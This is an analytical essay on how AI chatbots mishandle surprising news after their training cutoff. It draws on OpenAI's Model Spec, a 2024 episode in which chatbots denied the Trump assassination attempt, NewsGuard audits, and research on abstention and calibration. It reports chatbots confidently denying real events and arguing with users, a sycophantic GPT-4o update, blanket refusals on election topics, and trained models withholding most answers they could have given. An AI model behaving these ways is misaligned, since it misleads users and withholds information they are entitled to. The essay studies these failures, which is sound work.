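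Bing's stubbornness doesn't settle the question, because it isn't clear whether Bing had any resistance training. Willison guessed that Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead of training Bing on human feedback, which OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. He based this on a leaked document that appeared to contain Bing's instructions, including one to search whenever a user wanted information. Commenters on Google DeepMind's research still disagree about how Microsoft trained Bing.

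No published experiment appears to have trained a model to resist misinformation and then measured whether it believes real news from after its training cutoff. Experiments on pushback have shown that one-sided training can make small models refuse correct answers, but they used trivia and exam questions. Guo and colleagues used recent events, but they briefed models rather than training them.

Resistance training may therefore have contributed to these denials, but there is stronger evidence that ChatGPT failed to search and that example answers led Gemini to question the date.

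Google DeepMind's method could test fairly directly whether resistance training makes chatbots deny real news. Researchers would take the fine-tuning examples in which the model corrects a premise or holds firm against a user, and replace the answers with those of a model that does so less often. They would then test the retrained model on true and false claims about events after its cutoff, with and without a news report in the prompt. If it accepted more true news than a model retrained with the same number of random replacements, resistance training would be part of the cause. Its answers to the false claims would show whether it also believed more hoaxes.

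## How do developers weigh the two errors?

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks the answers a model can give from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. By this standard, confidently endorsing a hoax and answering "That didn't happen" about a real raid are equally bad, because both are confident wrong answers.

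A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much worse one is than the next, so it can't determine how sure a model should be before it commits to an answer. In practice, the balance between the two errors depends more on OpenAI's specific rules and on which errors the company and its critics choose to measure. Most of those rules and measures guard against accepting false claims.

### Rules for claims that a model cannot confirm

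OpenAI names the training cutoff as one cause of uncertainty. It wants models to express uncertainty that would or should affect what a user does, especially where a mistake could do serious harm. It suggests phrases such as "If my information is up to date". If a user asked about a raid that happened after the training cutoff, a model following this rule would say that it has no record of the raid and that its information may be old.

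One of OpenAI's worked examples comes fairly close to breaking news. A user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation. In the preferred answer, the model describes what reports suggest, offers possible reasons and adds that neither company has officially confirmed anything. OpenAI treats a confident explanation as a violation, along with the reply that it is hard to say because everything is speculation. The preferred answer would be a good way to handle surprising news, since the model passes on a report without vouching for it. But a model without a search tool has no reports to pass on, and the rule against the evasive reply might push it towards guessing.

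In another example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI wants the model to search the web and faults an answer based on the 2022 census because "Knowledge is likely out of date". Any model can recognize that a population figure goes out of date, but it is harder to recognize that a long-serving president's name can too.

The rules on disagreement mostly guard against the opposite error. Under these rules, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model should not change its stance "solely to agree with the user". The word "solely" lets the model change its mind for other good reasons, such as a newspaper report the user supplies. Applied literally, though, the rule about phrasing would make a model ignore useful evidence in the question itself. People seldom ask why a particular president is in American custody unless something has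 happened, so the question is weak evidence that something has. A model with no record of the event should at least treat the question as a reason to search.

OpenAI illustrates pushback with a user who thinks the Earth is flat. The model mentions the scientific consensus and asks why the user brought it up. If the user simply insists, the model stands by the consensus and adds that it isn't there to persuade anyone. OpenAI wants such corrections never to become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". This limits the damage when the model is wrong, as Bing's chatbot and Gemini 3 were when they kept arguing with users about the year. But the flat-Earth example doesn't show when a model should give way, because the user has no chance of being right.

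Under the strictest relevant rule, which concerns delusions, the model should acknowledge a user's feelings without affirming an "ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. A model with an old training cutoff could mistake a frightened user's true account of an astonishing event for such a belief. In OpenAI's example, a user claims that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The model neither agrees nor flatly denies it, but asks whether the newscasters have ever mentioned something unrelated to what the user was thinking. This approach handles the risk rather well, because a question like that would do little harm to a user who was telling the truth.

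These rules also differ in authority. Root-level rules come only from the Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that users can explicitly override user-level rules, while guidelines are weak defaults that can be overridden without an explicit instruction. The table shows which error each rule mainly guards against.

| Rule in the October 2025 Spec | Authority | Error it mainly guards against |
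|---|---|---|
| Do not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may cause distress | Root | Wrongful acceptance |
| Do not change a stance solely to agree | User | Wrongful acceptance |
| Be forthright about knowledge and confidence | User | Both |
| Express uncertainty, including about outdated information | Guideline | Both |
| Gently correct factual inaccuracies | Guideline | Wrongful acceptance |
| Do not avoid a topic because it is sensitive | Guideline | Neither; it discourages silence |

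Among the rules that address only one of the errors, the two with the most authority address wrongful acceptance. No rule in the table is aimed mainly at wrongful rejection, although the rules on uncertainty would prevent much of it if models followed them. Authority determines which instruction wins when two conflict, but it is a poor guide to how much practice a model gets at each rule in training.

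### The October 2026 revision and other developers

OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that flatly denied an event after its cutoff would violate this value, because it would be presenting a gap in its knowledge as a fact about the world.

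Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and considers them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The older flat-Earth example has the same weakness. A harder example would be a user who correctly reports, without a link, that a head of state was captured that morning.

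Under a new root-level rule, OpenAI wants its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task shows signs of being a simulation or an evaluation. The rule covers models' actions rather than their beliefs about the news, but a similar default of treating dates and documents as real would address the behaviour Andrej Karpathy saw when Gemini 3 dismissed real articles as fakes.

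Mowshowitz contrasts the "rules of action" in OpenAI's Spec with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The wording of individual principles can still matter a great deal. Anthropic's earlier principle on conspiracy theories relied partly on a claim's reputation. OpenAI's wording refers to evidence instead, allowing a model to explain that certain theories have no factual support but not to condemn them wholesale. A true report with a bad reputation would fare better under OpenAI's wording if the model has some evidence to consult. If it has none, it could wrongly conclude that none exists.

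In late 2023, Google announced that it would restrict some election-related questions on its AI tools. The following summer, its Gemini chatbot responded to questions about politics with "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now". Refusing to answer avoids both errors, but it also withholds correct answers.

### What OpenAI did after the sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update, whose training rewarded thumbs-up clicks, had made the model too eager to agree with users. OpenAI later made a sycophancy score part of the reward for GPT-5. By October 2025, the Spec had a section against sycophancy, which describes the ideal assistant as a "firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that hands out praise.

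These measures all push models away from agreement. That was a sensible response to a model that agreed too much, but the experiments on pushback showed that such training can overshoot when the examples contain only users who are wrong. A sycophancy score can't detect this by itself, because it penalizes only flattery, and a model that refuses to believe a user about a real event hasn't flattered anyone. BullshitBench has the same limitation.

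OpenAI has since built a broader test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents evaluations of how well models follow the Spec, which covers honesty and factuality as well as style and risky requests. Tests based on the Spec could count wrongful rejections, because a confident denial of real news breaks OpenAI's rule on uncertainty. They would need to include questions about true events that the model has no record of, and users who are right to object.

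### A week of denials in July 2024

Before most chatbots routinely searched the web, their developers had to choose between an outdated answer and no answer. The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024) describes reporters' tests of how chatbots handled the attempted assassination of Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024 and the other political surprises of the following week.

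ChatGPT dismissed rumours of an assassination attempt on Trump as misinformation, and was still denying the attempt five hours after the shooting. By the next day it answered accurately and advised users to check other sources. Perplexity, which had access to current information, replied hours after the rally that there were "no reports of Trump or anyone else being shot or injured", even though the same answer included accurate information about the incident. It corrected this later that day.

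Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, answered that it had nothing recent or credible about an assassination attempt. That is a milder failure, but the word "credible" still suggests that the reports in circulation weren't credible. Meta had first blocked the assistant from answering questions about the shooting. After Meta lifted the block, the assistant sometimes denied that the shooting had happened, so the block had hidden this tendency without removing it from the underlying model.

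Blocks also remove correct answers. When the Post asked Meta AI who Trump's running mate was, it correctly named J.D. Vance, then quickly deleted the answer and replaced it with a message that thanked the user and linked to voting information. Microsoft's Copilot, which tended to have correct information fastest, almost immediately had the news that Joe Biden had dropped out of the race, but it declined to answer when asked who was running for president. Both chatbots withheld the news because of a separate restriction on political subjects, not because they lacked the information.

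The companies mostly replied that people should not rely on chatbots for breaking news. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that ChatGPT was not a real-time product. Perplexity's spokesperson recommended trusted news outlets and noted that less than 3% of its searches concerned current events. Meta referred the reporters to blog posts that mentioned only uses other than news, but when users asked Meta AI what to use it for, its suggestions included asking for news updates. Telling users to check elsewhere is a weak excuse for a chatbot's confident denial of real news, because the denial gives them a reason not to check.

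### Fewer refusals, more falsehoods

Over the next year chatbots became much more willing to answer. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Oppenheimer's *Trusting chatbots for news?* reports that the ten chatbots tested repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The Decoder adds that by then they never declined to answer.

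McKenzie Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, told Oppenheimer that the two changes were connected. Chatbots used to explain that their training ended on a certain date and that they couldn't discuss later events. Almost all of them now search the web, including social media, so they pick up material from what she calls "a very polluted information ecosystem".

A chatbot that stops declining to answer will repeat more falsehoods even if its accuracy on the questions it answers stays the same. Suppose it declines 30% of questions, repeats the falsehood on 18% and corrects it on 52%. If it starts answering every question and repeats and corrects falsehoods in the same proportions as before, it will repeat the falsehood on about 26% of questions.

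| | Declined | Repeated the falsehood | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented chatbot, before | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| Invented chatbot, answering everything | 0% | 26% | 74% |
| NewsGuard's average, August 2025 | 0% | 35% | 65% |

In this example, the share of repeated falsehoods rises by 8 points with no change in discernment. Corrections rise by 22 points, but a headline about repeated falsehoods would leave that out. The real increase in repeated falsehoods was 17 points. If chatbots had declined about 30% of the questions in 2024, roughly half of that increase would need another explanation, such as the polluted search results that Sadeghi describes.

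In August 2025, the rates at which the chatbots repeated falsehoods ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at 17% and ChatGPT at 40% (Euronews, 2025). The more exact figures in The Decoder, such as 16.67% and 56.67%, are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each chatbot gave about 30 answers. If so, Claude repeated three falsehoods and Gemini five, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the gap between Claude and Pi could not.

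The rates may have improved since then. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time in January 2026. This audit used ten claims, and the average depends on how hard they were, so the fall from 35% is weak evidence of progress.

### A perfect score and a missed shooting

A chatbot can do well on an audit of false claims and still deny true news, as Perplexity did in 2024. According to Euronews, NewsGuard found false claims in none of Perplexity's answers that year, compared with 46% of them in August 2025. Yet in July 2024, Perplexity told reporters that there were no reports of anyone being shot at Trump's rally. NewsGuard and the reporters asked different questions on different dates, so these results can't show that caution about false claims caused the denial.

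Two tests from August 2026 also started from falsehoods. For the first, NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025, and the American broadcaster NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), which leaves nearly a fifth of the answers somewhere in between. The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), meaning that the relevant links on the first page offered only false information.

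One test question combined a true event with a false claim about it. Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery in June 2026, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. The chatbots had to answer why Ukraine had bombed it. All six caught the false premise, and Gemini also mentioned the "major military strike" for which Russia was trying to deflect blame. Surprising news requires this kind of discernment, in which a model rejects the accusation but accepts that the event happened. But a chatbot that denied any attack would also have challenged the premise. The test would need a companion question about the real attack to tell these answers apart.

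Google objected that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare" and unrepresentative. The second objection is fair. Most questions probably don't come from foreign propaganda, so the 7% doesn't estimate how often chatbots mislead their users. But that is also a reason to add ordinary true news to the test, because an increase in wrongly rejected true claims would affect far more questions.

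In the other test, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several gave misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels, both before and after Full Fact published articles on those subjects, so having a correction on the web was not always enough to prevent the error. Like the NPR questions, this test measured whether chatbots accept false claims, but not how they would treat strange stories that were true.

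At least one test used only genuine material. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes how the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten pictures by photojournalists from prominent agencies. The pictures showed news events of a kind that often attracts misinformation, and the chatbots had to confirm whether each was real and identify its place, date and source. The article concludes that such tools often get this wrong when accuracy matters most. Only the first part of the task measures wrongful rejection, because a chatbot can fail to name the photographer without calling the photograph fake. A chatbot that believed every picture would pass that part, just as one that rejected every claim would pass the audits of false claims. Mixing the Tow Center's photographs with good forgeries would fix this.

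### Which error does more harm?

Developers have good reason to worry more about wrongful acceptance, because some falsehoods have sponsors who can adapt to a model's habits. Sadeghi told Oppenheimer that Russia and Iran have created hundreds of websites that pose as local news outlets, and that chatbots increasingly rely on such material. If a model believes any event that two outlets report, sponsors can supply two outlets, and the calculation that made a second independent report so persuasive no longer applies. A developer who makes a model more trusting can therefore expect organised attempts to exploit it, whereas nobody works on anything like that scale to make true events look false.

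Chatbots are also worse at judging claims that fact-checkers have not yet addressed. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and colleagues on false stories with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. In the first hours, fact-checkers have addressed neither hoaxes nor reports of real events, so a developer who tries to close the gap by making models more doubtful of unchecked stories will also make them doubt the first true reports.

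A chatbot's wrongful rejection of real news usually lasts less time than a false story, which can circulate for years. ChatGPT denied Biden's withdrawal immediately after he announced it but had the right answer an hour later, and it had stopped denying the Trump shooting by the next day. But people most want information in those first hours. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, described to the Post an "information vacuum" after a news event, which people try to fill from social media and search engines. A chatbot that calls the event misinformation at that point also casts doubt on accurate reports its user may have seen. Users who know the event happened have reason to distrust the chatbot's next correction, even if that correction is right.

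Denying a real event can also do political harm. Suppose a government attacks a monastery and blames its enemy. A chatbot helps that government if it repeats the accusation or if it assures people there was no attack, so doubt is not always a safe response to propaganda.

Declining to answer avoids these harms only if the user has a better source to turn to. OpenAI argues in the Spec that refusing to discuss a polarising topic or event is "itself a form of agenda", because it favours the accepted account. Its example is a question about the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square, where silence plainly helps the censors. The argument is weaker for an event that happened twenty minutes ago, because telling the user that the model can't confirm a report, and where to check it, is not a refusal to discuss it. Google's and Meta's refusals in 2024 were different because they covered whole subjects,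 regardless of what information the model had.

Developers also respond to what outsiders measure. Journalists have noticed both errors, and chatbots' denials of an assassination attempt and a president's capture made embarrassing stories, but these were scattered incidents. NewsGuard, by contrast, regularly publishes how often each chatbot accepts false claims, so readers can compare them. If a company makes its model more suspicious, its score in these audits is likely to improve within months. The resulting denials of real news go unnoticed until a journalist happens to ask the chatbot about the next astonishing event. An auditor could change that incentive with little extra work by adding a few true stories that sound like hoaxes to each round and publishing how many each chatbot denied.

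## Can searching and admitting uncertainty lower both errors?

A chatbot with no record of a reported event can deny it, endorse it, or say "I can't confirm this". Withholding judgement can lower both errors even if the chatbot gets no better at telling true claims from false ones, because the chatbot can decline to judge the claims it would most often get wrong.

Suppose a model's doubt scores for true and false claims form two bell curves whose means are 1.5 standard deviations apart (d′ = 1.5). If the model rejects every claim that scores above the midpoint and accepts the rest, it will wrongly reject 23% of true claims and wrongly accept 23% of false ones. If it instead withholds judgement on claims within half a standard deviation of the midpoint, both rates fall to 11%, although d′ is unchanged. But it then gives no verdict on 30% of claims, more than half of which it would have judged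 correctly.

### When to deny, endorse or withhold

How often a model should withhold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that denying a true claim costs 5, endorsing a false one costs 3, withholding always costs 1 and a correct verdict costs nothing. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the expected costs are:

denying = 5p

endorsing = 3(1 − p)

withholding = 1

The model should deny a claim when the expected penalty for denying, 5p, is less than the penalty of 1 for withholding, which means p is below 20%. It should endorse when 3(1 − p) < 1, or p is above 67%, and withhold in between. Without the option to withhold, it would switch from denying to endorsing at 37.5%, where either verdict has an expected penalty of 1.875, so withholding is useful only if its penalty is lower than that. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this kind of rule to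 a 1970 paper by Chow.

The table applies the rule to the capture of a president, again with an assumed 1 in 1,000 chance in any one month. People are also assumed to ask about such a capture 20 times more often if it has happened than if it has not. The reports are those from the first section, each 200 times more likely if the event is real than if it is not.

| What the model has to go on | Chance that it happened | Cost of denying | Cost of endorsing | Best response |
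|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's question, one month after the cutoff | 2% | 0.1 | 2.9 | Deny |
| The same question, two years after the cutoff | 33% | 1.6 | 2.0 | Withhold |
| One report, one month after the cutoff | 17% | 0.8 | 2.5 | Deny |
| Two independent reports, one month after the cutoff | 98% | 4.9 | 0.1 | Endorse |

For a single report, the choice between "false" and "unconfirmed" is close. The first section suggested that "unconfirmed" fits better, and the rule gives the same answer if the penalty for denying a true claim is more than about 6. The two rows about a user's question matter more for chatbots. A model that wrongly believes it is still the month after its cutoff will deny the event even if it follows the rule perfectly. Allowing a model to withhold judgment therefore does little if it is sure of the wrong date.

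### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can only help. Most tests of language models use the same grading, so a model that admits uncertainty scores lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. The incentive to guess is especially strong for true-or-false claims, because choosing the likelier verdict earns at least half a point on average and withholding a verdict earns nothing.

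OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, though it made almost three times as many errors.

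The same grading can discourage developers from fixing the problem. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues had each of four leading models answer every SimpleQA question twice and withhold a response if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered all four models' accuracy, with GPT-5's falling from 49% to 42%. When the scoring deducted a point for each error, withholding raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

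In general, if a right answer earns 1, withholding earns 0 and an error costs L, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds

L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 sets this threshold at 50% and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%. A penalty of 1 can teach a model to withhold on an open question, where its best guess may have only a 10% chance of being right, but not on a true-or-false claim, where the more likely verdict always has at least a 50% chance. Adding 1 to every outcome in the example above gives suitable rewards: +1 for a right verdict, 0 for withholding, −2 for endorsing a false claim and −4 for denying a true one.

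### Paying for "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained small models with reinforcement learning under two reward schemes. Both gave +1 for a correct answer. The binary scheme gave −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way scheme, TruthRL's standard version, gave 0 for withholding an answer and −1 for a wrong one. The training method compares several responses to the same question. If one response is wrong and another withholds an answer, the binary scheme scores them equally, so the model learns nothing from the difference.

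They also tested R-Tuning, an older method that uses example answers. They asked the model each training question 256 times, and if it never answered correctly, they changed the target answer to "I don't know". The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a test of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
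| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-way reward more than halved the errors and raised accuracy compared with the prompt alone. The binary reward produced slightly more correct answers, but the model almost stopped withholding answers.

A model can also fail by withholding answers too often. When Wei, Yang and colleagues gave half a point for withholding, the model withheld on about a third of the questions, and its correct answers fell to about 50%. The problem was much worse when R-Tuning was tested on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems outside its training. The model withheld on 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%, although it had solved 83.0% with a prompt alone. As with resist-only training, the model seems to have learned a response without learning when to use it.

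Instructions can also make models withhold too many answers. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions. The prompt offered three quarters of a point for withholding an answer, and the models did so on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point. When forced to answer, the models got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so they had been withholding many answers they could have got right. Adding "say if you can't confirm something" to a system prompt could likewise make a chatbot confirm almost nothing.

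Larger models respond to the threshold somewhat better. The four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' later paper declined to answer more often when the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 or 9 per error, they would still have scored higher by never answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, without any stated threshold, tended to decline only when its confidence fell below about 39%. If it used that threshold for true-or-false claims, it would never decline, because its confidence in the more likely verdict would always be at least 50%.

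All these experiments used questions with right answers, so none measured how often a model denies true claims and how often it endorses false ones. The closest test in *TruthRL* used questions that name two options, such as which of two things is larger. Errors fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while withheld answers rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the improvement came from more correct answers. *Veri-R1* (2025) is closer to the news problem because it uses reinforcement learning to train a model to search and then label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Researchers could measure both error rates by testing a model trained this way on true and false claims from after its cutoff.

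### Confidence that matches the odds

A model could also state how likely it is to be right and let the developer decide how serious each type of error is. This works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained for this by having a model give an answer and a confidence q, and rewarding it with

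reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for weather forecasts. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average score is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the chance of being right, and it is then p². An honest model therefore also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, stating 20% scores 0.04 on average, while bluffing with 90% scores about −0.45.

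Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to detect missing evidence. Accuracy was 63.0% with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, and 62.1% with the new reward. But the new reward cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03, and raised the AUC for separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones from 0.50 to 0.69. The AUC matters because a model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

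On six other datasets the gap was 0.21, smaller than the 0.46 from ordinary training but much larger than on HotpotQA. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) found that training with a Brier reward reduced the gap on trivia questions from 0.42 to 0.16, but left it at about 0.33 on school maths. News from after the cutoff is also unlike the training data, so a developer can't assume that calibration learned on trivia will carry over to it. These studies, too, scored answers to questions rather than verdicts on true and false claims.

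### Training models to follow Bayes' rule

Calibration concerns a single judgement, but a model following a breaking story has to update its judgement as reports arrive. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs during a conversation.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models the rule by example. In each of the task's five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. It has to infer whether the user cares about price, duration, stops or departure time. A simple program that applies Bayes' rule exactly picks the right flight 81% of the time after five rounds.

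The researchers fine-tuned three small models in two ways. One used examples from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted. The other used examples from the Bayesian program, including its mistakes.

| Model | Untrained, round 1 → 5 | Oracle examples, round 1 → 5 | Bayesian examples, round 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
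| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The Bayesian program was a better teacher than the oracle, even though it made mistakes. Its guesses reflect the evidence so far, whereas the oracle's early answers rely on information the model doesn't have. For news, this suggests labelling training examples by the evidence available at the time. After a single early report, the target answer might be "unconfirmed" even if the event turned out to be real.

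In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report that models trained on flight recommendations also did better at recommending hotels and products, and that the models learned to give more weight to choices that revealed a clearer preference. This weighting resembles giving more weight to a report with a higher likelihood ratio.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the trained Gemma model more closely. It made the same choice as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-trained version. This agreement did not change significantly with the order of the evidence or when the user made one random choice, but it fell when the user made three. The model's internal activations also contained estimates of the user's preferences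 close to those given by Bayes' rule.

In the flight task, nobody tries to deceive the model, and every possible user is equally likely at the start. Judging news requires a realistic prior and an estimate of how much to trust each source, and the training provides neither. If a model starts with a one-in-a-million prior for an event, it will still reject two good reports of it, even if it updates correctly.

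### What happens after the cutoff

*RealFactBench* shows how much withholding a verdict and searching might help with recent claims. It contains about 6,000 true and false claims, many from fact-checking websites, and lets models answer "Unknown". The researchers compared models' performance on claims from before 2024 and claims from 2025 onwards. The table gives the correlation between models' verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

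| Model | Correlation, older claims | Correlation, recent claims | "Unknown", older claims | "Unknown", recent claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.47 | 0.29 | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 6.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | −0.02 | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 10.8% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.36 | −0.07 | 8.3% | 29.8% |

GPT-4o withheld a verdict almost four times as often on recent claims, so its withholding partly reflected the limits of its knowledge. But it still gave a verdict on 71% of them, with results no better than chance. If half the claims are true, random verdicts carry an average penalty of 2 under the penalties used earlier, twice that of withholding. The two sets contain different claims, so some of the drop may be because the recent ones were harder. The scores also combine the two errors, so a model that called every claim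 false could have the same correlation as one that called every claim true.

Withholding on all the recent claims would have been better than guessing, but it would have told users nothing about them. Search can do more because new evidence, unlike a changed threshold, moves the doubt scores of true and false claims further apart. If two sources of evidence are independent and the model combines them well, then

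combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Suppose a model has a d′ of 0.3 on recent claims from memory alone and would have 2.0 from search results alone. Using both gives it about 2.02. With a threshold halfway between the curves, adding search lowers both error rates from 44% to about 16%, which no change of threshold could achieve with memory alone.

In *TruthRL*, the Llama model trained with the three-way reward was tested on four sets of questions. Without documents, it answered an average of 31.0% correctly and 20.5% wrongly, and withheld an answer to the rest. With retrieved documents, it answered 44.4% correctly and 18.8% wrongly. Most of the additional correct answers replaced withheld ones.

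*RealFactBench* also tested search, but in a way that overstates its benefits. To save money, the researchers gave Moonshot-V1 and GPT-4o search tools only for claims that each had misjudged. Moonshot-V1 corrected 60% of its errors and GPT-4o corrected 53%, but random guessing would also have corrected about half. Search could hardly have lowered the models' scores, because the test left out the claims they had judged correctly, where misleading search results might have caused new errors.

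*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* provides better evidence. It tested chatbots with search on emerging news, and 88.1% of their 12,600 answers were right. The best models reached about 95%. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test of current events, the best systems with retrieval got about 60% in 2022 and just over 80% in 2024. These results depend on the chatbot starting a search, and the questions gave chatbots little chance to deny real news.

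### Few reports, copied reports and conflicting ones

A search may find nothing in the first minutes after an event. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) lets a model refute a claim if a thorough search finds no support. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by language models, instead lets its checker refute a claim only if a source contradicts it. Otherwise, the checker must answer "insufficient".

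In an audit of 20,092 claims from the same project, *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports that outside sources confirmed 94% of claims about the least obscure subjects but only 56% about the most obscure, while they contradicted less than 2% throughout. A checker that labeled claims false when sources neither confirmed nor contradicted them would have rejected more than 40% of the claims about the most obscure subjects.

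Bayes' rule shows when finding nothing is evidence against a claim. Suppose a model gives a report of a president's capture a 33% chance of being true, then searches for it. A day after the reported capture, the search might find nothing 1% of the time if the report were true and 95% of the time if it were false. An empty search would then lower the probability to about 0.5%, and the model should deny the claim. Ten minutes after the reported capture, those figures might be 90% and 99%. An empty search would then lower the probability only to about 31%, and the model should withhold judgment. A scientific consensus has had years to appear in published sources, so treating an empty search as refutation is much safer there than in breaking news.

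When reports do appear, many may be copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) showed language models claims with up to ten reports from invented news outlets. Gemini Pro accepted 76% of claims with three identical reports and all of them with three differently worded ones. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% with identical reports but 34% with varied ones. Neither pattern is a sound way to judge whether reports are independent, since anyone can have a language model reword a false story. When the claims were about invented people, on whom the models had no prior information, the models accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates. Search raises discernment only if the results for true and false claims differ, and the text alone may not. A model also needs information about who published a report and where that publisher got it.

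After searching, a model has to rely on what it finds. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that models often kept their verdict after researchers removed the evidence supporting it, apparently because they were relying partly on memory. Its remedy is to add training examples that lack this evidence, so that the model learns not to give the same verdict without it. For surprising news, developers would also need examples in which new evidence overrides the model's memory.

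A fact-checking system needs a fourth answer for cases where reports conflict. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) can label a claim supported, refuted, lacking enough information or subject to conflicting evidence. A program then checks the label. It accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the model judged, with a confidence of 0.6 or more, that at least one passage points that way. If passages point in opposite directions, it accepts only "conflicting evidence". This would prevent the model from flatly denying a claim based on memory alone. But a government that wants to cast doubt on a true report may then need to publish only one convincing denial.
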